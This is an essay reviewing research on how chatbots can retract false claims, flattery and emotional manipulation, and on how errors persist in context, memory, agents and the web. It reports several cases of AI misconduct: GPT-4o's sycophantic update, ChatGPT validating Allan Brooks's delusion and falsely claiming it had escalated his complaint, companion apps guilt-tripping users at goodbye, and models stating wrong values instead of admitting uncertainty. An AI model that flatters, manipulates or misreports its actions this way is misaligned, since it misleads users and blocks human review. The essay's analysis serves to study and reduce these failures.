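One study tested three kinds of correction on real photographs with false captions, in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw no correction, links to sources, a written explanation, or a chatbot that asked a question at each of five steps before giving a verdict. The main analysis of immediate effects covered about 2,200 people. Only the chatbot significantly improved their ability to tell true items from false ones, by a tiny 0.07 points or so on a 5-point scale. All three corrections made people slightly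 less willing to share the false items.

A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points relative to the control group, enough to wipe out the gain. Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the chatbot left people in India somewhat worse at judging even claims it had never discussed. The evidence for harm is thin, because the pooled decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.09) and the evidence relies on two striking results picked from many comparisons within countries. Jaidka and colleagues defend these two results as well powered, but they calculated power from the observed effects, and power calculated that way is always high when the p-value is small.

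The paper is inconsistent about when the control group learned which items were false. One passage says the group learned this only after the second session, while another says it got the correct captions at the end of each session. The other participants learned which items were false when they received their corrections. If the second account is right, the control group had also received corrections before the retest, and the chatbot's advantage could have disappeared without anyone forgetting anything.

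Rani and colleagues followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. Each time, participants judged four news items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When people had started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

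People gained little skill of their own from this. At the start of the last session, before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than a month earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. On new items right after the chatbot conversations, it was 15.3 points lower than a month earlier, almost entirely because people failed to recognise fakes. Rani and colleagues warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. Their figures fit a milder explanation, that the conversations tired people or briefly made them rely on help, since people had partly recovered by the start of the next session. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group that took the same tests over a month without it.

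The study doesn't show whether the individual corrections lasted either. Participants saw a few old items again in later sessions, but the researchers left those out of this analysis.

Rani and colleagues also looked for chatbot habits that correlated with better independent judgement. Over the four weeks, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did better on fakes before receiving any help (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start did worse (–0.31). This suggests correcting people by questioning them, but these are correlations from a small sample, with many habits tested, and more capable participants may have drawn better questions out of the model. The chatbot in the three-country trial was built around such questions, and its advantage was gone within a week.

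## Taking back flattery, affection and other emotional influence

The corrections in those experiments all addressed a claim, such as a false caption or a story about chemtrails. A chatbot can also influence people without making a claim that a fact-checker could test. It may tell a user "your idea is brilliant", answer a goodbye with "I will miss you", or describe a harmless symptom in an alarming tone. If the praise later proves excessive or the alarm unfounded, there may be no false sentence to correct, and the user may still feel proud or frightened.

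### Three kinds of emotional output

In the simplest case, emotional language accompanies a false statement. If a chatbot writes "I'm so worried, those tablets may already have ruined your liver", a retraction can explain why the claim about the liver is false, as with any other error. It should also say that the alarm was unjustified, since someone could accept the fact and stay anxious. Praise can often be treated the same way. "Your idea is brilliant" is an opinion, but a user who is told this about a business plan will probably conclude that customers exist and that the plan is worth investing some savings in. A retraction can state and assess those implied claims.

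Claims about the system's own feelings are harder to retract, because nobody can disprove "I will miss you" by looking something up. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models drift away from their usual assistant character, considers nuanced replies more appropriate than flatly denying that an AI could have subjective experience. The system can still say firmly that it doesn't spend the evening waiting for the user to come back, because a language model computes only when it has text to process. It could add that it had no good basis for claiming to miss anyone, and tell the user not to stay for its sake.

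Emotional pressure may contain no claim to correct. A question such as "You're leaving already?" can't be false. But a retraction can also tell users not to rely on an output, so the chatbot can explain that the question served to keep them in the chat and that they don't have to answer it. The chatbot also has to stop pressuring them. If it apologises and does the same the next evening, the apology is as empty as one for a factual error that it keeps repeating.

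| Kind of output | Example | What a retraction could consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language around a false or implied claim | "This plan is brilliant, you can't lose" | The claim, why it is wrong, and a sober assessment in its place |
| A claim about the system's own feelings | "I will miss you" | What is known about the system, what is uncertain, and a release from any obligation |
| Pressure without a claim | "You're leaving already?" | A description of the pressure, and no more of it |

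### Liking that survives the removal of its grounds

In *Affective Perseverance*, Sherman and Kim (2002) tested whether a feeling can outlast the belief that produced it. Students who knew no Chinese learned English meanings for 20 Chinese characters. Half the meanings were pleasant, such as "peace", and half were unpleasant, such as "disease". The students then saw the characters in pairs, one with each kind of meaning, and chose the one they liked better.

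After a one-minute break, the computer told the students that the meanings were wrong and taught them new, neutral ones, such as "calendar". Then they chose again. If the old meanings had lost all influence, they would have picked the formerly pleasant character half the time.

| Study | Students | New meanings | Chose the "pleasant" character before | And after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Neutral | 73.7% | 59.6% |
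| 2 | 22 | Neutral | Not asked | 57.5% |
| 3 | 19 | Neutral, with a book to check them in | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 18 | Opposite in feeling | 63.4% | 35.6% |

About 40% of the preference above the 50% line survived in Study 1, and 48% survived in Study 3. Study 2 left out the first round of choices, so its students weren't merely trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. The students had also mostly learned the new meanings. In Study 3 they picked a synonym of the true meaning 84.2% of the time, and in pairs where they had both meanings right, they still preferred the formerly pleasant character 62.4% of the time.

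In Study 4, "peace" became "deformity" and "disease" became "trust", and the preference reversed completely. Sherman and Kim conclude that information carrying the opposite feeling changes a feeling much more than neutral information does.

The groups were small, and a mild liking for a character, learned minutes earlier, is very different from attachment to a companion app. But the four results agree, and they suggest that telling a user "I can't really judge your business plan" would leave some of the good feeling from "brilliant" in place. A frank list of the plan's weaknesses might remove more, because it provokes some feeling itself. Reassurance is the opposite feeling for an alarming answer and is easy to offer, but the opposite of affection would be coldness, and it is hard to recommend that a chatbot treat a lonely user coldly to correct an earlier message.

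Reassurance may not be enough either. Sherman and Kim cite a 1991 study of women whose mammograms had looked suspicious but whose further tests found no cancer. The women still had substantial anxiety about breast cancer afterwards. The study was not an experiment, but it concerns a real fear, and an AI system that wrongly suggests a serious illness could cause a similar fear that lasts even after a correction.

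### Belief echoes

In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that negative political information kept shaping attitudes toward people after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls the remaining effect a belief echo.

Her dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2014), distinguishes two ways an echo can arise. In an affective echo, the accusation moves people's evaluation more than its correction does, largely without their noticing. In a cognitive echo, people accept that the accusation is false but reason that other accusations are now more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared across party lines, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the accusation suited a person's existing politics. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that her friend's message sounds manipulative, then takes it back. She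 might believe the retraction but still feel a little cooler toward the friend, or start rereading the friend's older messages for other signs of manipulation.

*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments that measured how much a refuted accusation still lowers people's opinion of a candidate. Participants saw mock social media posts about many fictional candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted, and others faced none. Participants rated the wrongly accused candidates lower, by about half a standard deviation immediately (0.56 with 437 people and 0.50 with 517). The gap was about 0.27 standard deviations roughly half an hour later and again two days later.

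The gap remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only candidates for whom people later recognised both the accusation and its refutation, so forgetting the refutation can't be the main cause. Effects on the immediate ratings were larger among people who said they relied more on intuition, younger people, and people who knew less about digital media.

These results conflict with the experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, in which people mostly discounted a retracted accusation against a man. They re-rated him repeatedly as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the latest statement, the retraction. Chatbot users don't normally rate how they feel about something after each message, so the results with the larger effects may be the better guide.

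### Whether emotion makes a false claim harder to retract

*Terrorists brought down the plane!* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai, 2011) tested whether emotional falsehoods are harder to retract than neutral ones. Participants read reports of a fictitious plane crash that first blamed either a terrorist attack or bad weather, then retracted that cause and blamed a faulty fuel tank instead. The terrorist version affected how participants said they felt, but in all three experiments it kept no more influence after the retraction than the weather version.

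This result fits badly with the idea that feelings make people cling to a belief, but it conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because they measured different things. The plane-crash study tested whether emotional content changes how much people keep relying on a retracted claim. Sherman and Kim tested whether people still liked something, and Thorson measured attitudes. A person could stop blaming terrorists for the crash and still feel uneasy about flying.

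The plane-crash retraction also came with a new explanation, which accounts for much of the effect of ordinary corrections. The researchers deliberately used moderate emotion, the sort that news reports produce. Their result is good evidence that a false claim in an alarming tone needs no special kind of factual correction, but it has little bearing on months of affectionate conversation.

### Praise can overshoot when it is withdrawn

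Thorson's and Cohen's participants read accusations, whereas flattery is positive. *Beliefs Don’t Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) reports three experiments in which false good news about a politician, unlike those accusations, did not keep its influence after it was corrected. In the first, 253 students read about Michael Davis, an invented state senator. A control group read only biographies. A second group also read that he had sponsored a bill offering free university tuition. A third group read that story followed by a correction, which apologised for a journalist's mistake and credited the bill to a different senator, Harold Davis.

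On a 10-point scale of warmth, Michael scored 6.6 in the control group and 7.1 among students who believed the story. After the correction he scored 5.8, well below his score without any praise, although the error wasn't his. Cobb and colleagues argue that people try to subtract the influence they think the false story had on them. People overestimate how much good news about a politician moved them, so they subtract too much. With bad news, they underestimate the influence and subtract too little.

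Another possible reason in this experiment is that Michael suffered by comparison with Harold, whose score the correction raised to 7.0. Cobb and colleagues suggest a similar contrast to explain why Harold's score fell to 6.0 when Michael got the credit.

If the pattern holds for flattery, a user who learns that the praise for her business plan was empty might think worse of the plan than if she had never asked. But she would be judging her own work, and people usually start with a better opinion of themselves than of politicians. The suicide-note experiments by Ross and colleagues are closer to her case, because students falsely praised for their ability kept a higher opinion of it than students falsely criticized. Cobb and colleagues point out that those experiments had no control group without feedback, so all the lasting difference could have come from the criticism. The evidence doesn't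 settle whether withdrawn flattery leaves people too confident or not confident enough. A retraction that covers the plan's strengths as well as its weaknesses guards against both.

No published trial has tested what happens when a chatbot retracts an emotional output. In a fairly simple trial, a chatbot would praise some participants' plans extravagantly, then give them a bare retraction, a neutral statement or a full assessment. Researchers would then measure how much of their own money participants were willing to put into the plans. A comparison group would need to receive the same full assessment without the earlier praise. Otherwise, the results would be hard to interpret for the same reason as those of the conspiracy debrief.

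### OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o

The largest retraction of flattery so far was a software rollback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

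OpenAI traced the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept it in check. The new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a trial group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI explained the failure openly and in some detail, but neither of its two public posts told people which of their conversations the update had affected or which answers to distrust. The rollback changed only later replies, and earlier ones stayed unmarked in users' chat histories. Someone who had asked on 26 April whether to leave a job or stop a medicine, and had been encouraged to do so, would have had to read the company's blog, remember the date of the conversation, and work out that the reply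 had come from the faulty version.

In the chain from the first section, OpenAI noticed the error and acted on it within days, but its message failed to reach most of the people who needed it. Because the company knew when the update was running, it could have flagged each conversation from those days with a notice above it, saying that the model had been too ready to agree and offering to revisit the question.

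### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. The conversation began with a question about pi. ChatGPT praised his ideas, and he soon believed he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He tried to warn security agencies. Hill and Freedman told his story in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, published in the *New York Times* in August 2025, after reading the full transcript.

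Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for a reality check, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing the theory after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT, it eventually conceded that it had been reinforcing a story that wasn't real.

This retraction had some merit because the chatbot named the false belief and admitted its part in it. But it came only after Brooks had learned the truth elsewhere, and the same chatbot had assured him dozens of times that it was being honest. His only reason to trust its last statement more than the earlier ones was that an outside source now agreed with it.

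When Brooks then wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. It had no way to do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcript in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (October 2025). A user who believed such a message might well not complain to anyone, so a false promise like this can prevent the human review it describes. Developers can prevent this fairly easily by giving the model a real reporting tool or by having the app show a contact form whenever the model mentions a report.

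Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published earlier that year on about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers labeled more than 85% of the messages as unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. These labels are unverified, but such high rates in one conversation would have justified having a person read it.

### Whether models challenge a delusion they have encouraged

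The press calls cases like this AI psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and nobody has established that chatbots cause it. Most reported cases start with everyday use and develop gradually as the chatbot affirms one unusual belief after another.

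Gradual drift is a problem for retraction because no single message may be bad enough to retract. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes the same problem in testing, where each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a person losing touch with reality. A useful retraction would have to cover the whole pattern ("for the past two weeks I have agreed with you too readily about this theory") and then go through the conclusions the user drew.

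Several researchers have tested whether models at least stop encouraging a delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the places where one was appropriate.

In its best example of resistance, the user wants the chatbot to be a soulmate called Johnny. The model declines the name and the role. When the user talks of joining it in its world, the model treats this as a possible wish to die and replies that it doesn't exist anywhere the user could join it. It repeatedly gives contact details for help, and at the twelfth message it urges the user to call emergency services immediately. Once a model in this study had intervened, it tended to continue. But all the models did poorly when the danger was implicit.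 In one script, the user asked about starting a commune, which was a cover for forming a cult, and the model gave clear instructions.

In the soulmate example, the model had objected before the delusion took hold, so it had no encouragement to take back. Changing course after weeks of agreement is a harder test. Hill and Freedman tried something similar when they had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take over Brooks's conversation at various points. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks brought it up in a new chat, which suggests that the earlier conversation was a large part of the problem.

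Newer models may differ more. *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, by Nicholls and colleagues (2026), compared five models and, according to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, showed that accumulated conversation makes their behaviour diverge. The same critique notes that the script adapted to each model's replies, which makes the comparison less controlled, and that the simulated delusions weren't about the AI itself. The second limitation is significant because a model that has let a user believe it is conscious has to correct a claim about itself. Such claims are common in the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm and found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in about a fifth of its messages.

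*AI Psychosis* (2026) scored simulated users on how much delusion-related language they used in conversations with a model. The score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn among users modelled on people who had used such language before, and fell by 0.018 in a comparison group. Giving the model the user's current score before each reply slowed the rise. A model may therefore respond better if an oversight layer tracks the user's state and reports it to the model.

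The other experiment altered the model's internal state. *The Assistant Axis* describes a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about whether it was conscious, but gradually came to encourage a user's belief that they were uncovering its consciousness, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. The researchers then re-ran the conversation with activation capping, which keeps the internal state from moving too far from that of an ordinary assistant. With capping, Qwen did not reinforce the delusion and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. This is a single example, and the capping was in place from the start, so it prevented the encouragement rather than repairing its effects.

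Most of these measures reward resistance, so a model could do well on them by becoming sensible at message 40 without ever mentioning messages 1 to 39. The user would then have contradictory replies in the same conversation. A better test would also record whether the model says its earlier replies were wrong.

### Manipulative goodbyes and how to detect them

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular apps. More than a third of the replies pressured the user to stay, such as by using guilt, hinting at what the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger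 rather than enjoyment.

A retraction such as "sorry, I shouldn't have pressed you to stay" gives the user one more reason not to leave the conversation. It would do less harm at the start of the next one. Stopping the pressure before the user sees it is better still, and a streaming guardrail with a short buffer could do that if it can recognise manipulation.

Emotional influence is harder to recognise than threats or insults, because "I'll be here if you need me" may be kind to one person and manipulative to another. The dataset *MentalManip* (2024) contains 4,000 film dialogues labelled for manipulation, and the leading models of the time struggled to identify it. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists in 2025 to judge whether model replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier trained on such judgements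 will reflect that disagreement, so a company shouldn't let it retract messages on its own. Farewells are an easier place to start, because a goodbye is easy to spot and a decent reply is short.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Lawmakers have so far relied on a simpler measure, which is telling users that they are talking to an AI. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws also require a procedure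 for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Such a reminder corrects only the false belief that the user is talking to a person. Like the standing disclaimers discussed earlier, it doesn't identify which compliments to discount. Brooks knew throughout that he was talking to software, but he mistakenly trusted its assessment of his mathematics. A reminder that it was a machine would not have corrected that mistake.

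There is little direct evidence that reminders protect people. They should help someone who is confused about whether they are talking to an AI, including a child, and a pause after three hours may be useful whatever the notice says. People who knew a companion app was an AI when they chose it learn nothing new from the reminder.

The public health researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders can do harm. Someone who already feels isolated, and whose main source of comfort is a chatbot, may feel lonelier when reminded again that it isn't human. They also worry that a reminder could strengthen a wish to leave the human world and join the chatbot, the danger that the scripted soulmate conversation was built around. Their argument draws on related research, not a trial of the notices the laws require, so it doesn't show that the laws do more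 harm than good. It does count against repeating the same wording at set intervals. A user who has just described a bad day might be better served by a reminder that comes at another moment and mentions a friend they spoke of earlier, though no one has yet compared the two approaches.

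## Errors that outlive the conversation

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the leftover antibiotics that it was wrong, and she believes the correction. The false answer is still in the conversation, and the model processes it again for every new reply. The app may have saved a note that antibiotics cure her colds. She may have forwarded the answer to her sister or let an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) order more tablets, and someone may have posted the answer on a health forum.

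| Where the false answer survives | What has to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The context window | The text the model reads before its next reply | The provider, or the user by starting a new chat |
| The assistant's saved memory | The saved note and any later notes based on it | The provider, or the user if the app shows the notes |
| A document or message sent on | Every copy | The recipients, once the user warns them |
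| Another agent's input | The input and anything the agent did because of it | Whoever runs that agent |
| A web page | The page, its copies, and models trained on them | Site owners, search companies and AI developers |

The provider can't contact the sister, so a retraction will reach her only if the woman passes it on. The chatbot could at least ask the woman whether she has shared the answer and offer to draft a note.

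### How earlier errors lead to later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task. In each turn, the model received a five-letter word, looked up its number in a list, and added the number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves and varied how many were wrong. They counted a new reply as right if it added the number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

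Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect when the history was free of errors but got worse when it wasn't, so conversation length can't explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake. Telling models to check their answers only partly solved the problem, and removing earlier turns reduced it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they did not refer to those answers in their written reasoning. A chatbot often has to refer to what it said earlier, so reasoning may protect it less in conversation.

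*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in real conversations. A second model labelled 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) as polluted by earlier replies, and 27 of these repeated a false fact. The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with filler text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested, though in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it. This shows that the content of the earlier replies matters, not just the length of the conversation. However, some errors would probably have disappeared on a second try anyway, and a model can't copy a false fact that is no longer there.

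*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

When a user reveals a problem bit by bit and the model misreads it early on, the error tends to persist in later answers. In ordinary chats, however, Huang and colleagues found that removing all the model's replies made later answers slightly worse, because users sometimes refer to those replies. Deleting them all is therefore a poor general remedy.

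### Whether to correct the text or delete it

A correction leaves the false statement in the context window. Ding (2026) tested how this affects models in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, using short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The models then continued the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". A control text also mentioned Thursday, but as the day of a dinner unrelated to the meeting.

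In eight of nine open models, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" to between 1.8 and 10 times those in the control text. It lowered the odds in the ninth. The eight models could still have given Monday the higher probability, so this comparison doesn't establish Ding's claim that they "still prefer" the corrected value.

A model computes its hidden states for a word when it reads the word, and a later correction can't change them. In six of the models, stopping the answer from attending to the withdrawn statement didn't change the statement's effect on the answer, because the statement had already influenced the hidden states for the later text, including the correction. The effect disappeared only when Ding stopped all the later text from attending to the statement. Software that deletes a false answer would therefore also have to make the model reprocess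 the rest of the conversation. Ding concludes that adding a correction is weaker than removing the text, although the experiment used templated sentences rather than a chatbot's own answers.

Deleting conversation history can also make a model perform worse. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), one model scored 51.3 points lower after losing its whole history and 37.1 points lower after losing the first 40%. Another did slightly better after a deletion but became far more likely to get stuck repeating itself when the deletion came mid-session. Removing only the faulty passage is safer, and *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes letting users do this by correcting or pruning earlier turns themselves.

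The user needs to see which claim was wrong. An app could keep the flagged answer and its correction on the screen but replace them in the model's context with one sentence, such as "An earlier answer about antibiotics and colds was wrong; antibiotics do not act on viruses." Backtracking instead hides the discarded text from the user but leaves it in the model's context. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked at least as well as the full replies. This makes one-sentence replacements plausible, but they did not test them on retractions.

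### Old notes in the assistant's memory

An assistant's memory can hold both a false claim and its correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements per question and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the set contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors repeated the outdated fact.

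The test probably exaggerates the danger for real retractions, because its artificial updates often replaced a true statement with a false one. For example, an early statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models' training therefore biased them towards the old version, but it would often bias them towards the new one when a chatbot corrects a real mistake.

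Poikarayil and colleagues suggest retiring outdated facts or marking them as inactive. *Transfiver* (2026) compares two ways to do this, using 44 records of real interactions and three models. One leaves the old entry out of the current prompt, and the other marks it as retracted in memory. Both worked equally well at first, with 29 to 31 up-to-date answers out of 44, depending on the model. On the next turn, leaving the entry out gave only 19 to 23, because the omission lasted just one turn. Marking the entry also allowed it to be restored, which is useful if the retraction was a mistake.

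*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a memory that links each outdated fact to its replacement. If there is no replacement, the old fact drops out of the working memory, though the original record remains. A retraction that offers no replacement would therefore remove "antibiotics cure her colds" from the working memory without leaving a note that the claim was false, so the model could repeat it.

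Many assistants save summaries, which can keep a wrong conclusion but lose the information needed to correct it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a shopping bill for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The right total is $46, but the model has accepted that the pens cost $27 altogether and has saved only "the total is $55". If the user later says that the price of the pens was wrong without giving the right price, the model can't work out the total.

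Kwon, an independent researcher, tested eight models, and four of them tended to answer with the wrong value anyway. The OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined, but when they had to fill in a required field, they entered the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. They never did so with an empty memory. Notes that kept the items and prices instead of the total made recovery possible in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote them, and in every case when a leading model did. By definition, nobody can recalculate a bill without the prices, so the useful finding is that models often state the old total instead of admitting that they can't recalculate it. A correction that supplies the right total avoids the problem.

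### When another agent has used the answer

Agents carry out many steps in a row, so even rare errors add up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which each of N steps succeeds with probability p, so all of them succeed with probability pᴺ. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps. This model leaves out recovery, but in 2,518 runs that the study cites, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In a fuller model, a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. The run's long-term survival depends mainly on how often someone or something detects the error and returns the run to a clean state.

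A retraction could alert the agent to a wrong memory if it arrives before the agent acts. Kwon also tested memories with a wrong conclusion on a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve customers. When the tools included a safe way to escalate the case, the leading models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time, compared with 78% to 96% for open models and GPT-4o mini. Without that option, only Claude Opus 4.8 refused, and the other three leading models also took the wrong action.

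If an agent has already ordered a woman's tablets based on a misleading answer, correcting the answer won't cancel the order. Whoever runs the agent has to cancel it, and needs a record of which answers led to which actions.

### Generated articles that become source material

A web page can spread a false answer to people and systems that never saw the original conversation. In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models that wrote short news-style articles about 12 facts, such as where NASA held a briefing. Each new article had two kinds of source:

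new article = model(outside accounts + earlier articles)

Two writers produced articles for five rounds. Each received 12 items, six of which gave the false account and two the true one. From the third round, one branch also received its own two previous articles, and the other received outside material of the same length. The results come from the last round, which had 96 articles in each branch.

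| Articles that | With outside material | With returned articles | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (–4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorse the false claim | 22 | 14 | –8.3 (–22.9 to 6.3) |
| Adopt the true account | 25 | 22 | –3.1 (–9.4 to 3.1) |

Liu emphasises that false claims became more common while endorsement of them fell. An article can report that "some say the briefing was in Houston" without agreeing, and the next writer can still pick up the false location from it. Only the increase in false claims is clearly distinguishable from chance, but Liu's main planned measure was endorsement. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi K2.6. The experiment shows how an error could persist in this way, but it is weak evidence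 that returned articles generally make the problem worse.

Liu then tested one corrective measure, replacing the false detail in past articles with a vague phrase. For example, "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The edits hardly helped across the 12 facts. With the past articles unchanged, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 of 48 after the edits. A repeat gave 36 in both conditions. The only clear improvement was for a false quotation outside the main set of 12, for which one model's count fell from two out of two articles to none in both runs. Another model improved on the quotation in only one run.

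The edits had little chance to work, because more than half of the past articles remained unedited and half of the writers' source items still contained the false account. Liu did not test removing those items or adding an explicit correction. The result suggests that correcting one web page will achieve little while many other pages repeat the claim.

### Full Fact's trial

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested whether publishing a correction improves what chatbots say. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a false claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They logged 39 major errors in the first five months, but Full Fact's account doesn't give the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

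Some answers improved. Every model that had wrongly accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself after the fact check appeared. Grok also stopped describing an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as real, and one Gemini model stopped claiming that Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

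The companies object to the method. OpenAI says that the developer interface Full Fact used doesn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google says that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result is weak evidence of what users of the website would have seen earlier. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from Full Fact, except where a model cited it, because other outlets may have debunked the same claims.

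The trial measured only later answers. Grok now gives the right answer about the ambulances, but someone who asked before the fact check and never asked again would still have the wrong one. In the four-link chain, that user's chance of receiving the correction may still be zero.

### What a recall by the provider would need

To reach users who have already received a misleading answer, the provider would first need to find the affected conversations. Answers from a faulty model version are fairly easy to trace if the provider records which version wrote each one. This would have worked for the flattering version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI rolled it back without marking its old replies. A single false claim is harder to find because a model can phrase it in many ways and give the right answer to other users.

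The provider would then have to judge which answers were wrong. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million conversations, of which 20,000 concern antibiotics and colds and 1,000 contain the false claim. Its checking software flags 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Conversations checked | False answers found | Other conversations flagged | Share of notices that are justified |
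|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| The 20,000 on the topic | 800 | 190 | 81% |

Searching by topic first makes the recall practical, and a published fact check could supply the topic and the correct information. Careful wording would limit the harm from the remaining 190 mistaken notices. Telling people "your answer was wrong" could lead some of them to abandon correct advice, but "if our chatbot told you that antibiotics cure colds, that was wrong" is true for everyone who reads it.

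The next problem is reaching the users. A notice above the original answer lets them see the misleading claim in context, but they may never reopen that conversation, so the app would also need to show a message at their next login. People who used the chatbot without an account may be unreachable. If another company built its app on the model, that company may be the only one able to contact the users, so the model's developer would have to ask it to send the notice.

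A recall also affects privacy, because the provider must keep old conversations and search them for sensitive subjects such as health. An email about "your question on antibiotics" could reveal that question to anyone who shares the inbox. The provider could send a neutral message and show the details only inside the account. It could also check a conversation only when the user reopens it, and leave deleted conversations deleted. A public list of withdrawn claims would not require searching anyone's chats, but probably few of the people affected would read it.

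### False statements about people under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate (Article 5(1)(d)) and gives people in the EU the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay (Article 16). These rules are difficult to apply to a chatbot because the model doesn't store facts in separate records that someone can edit.

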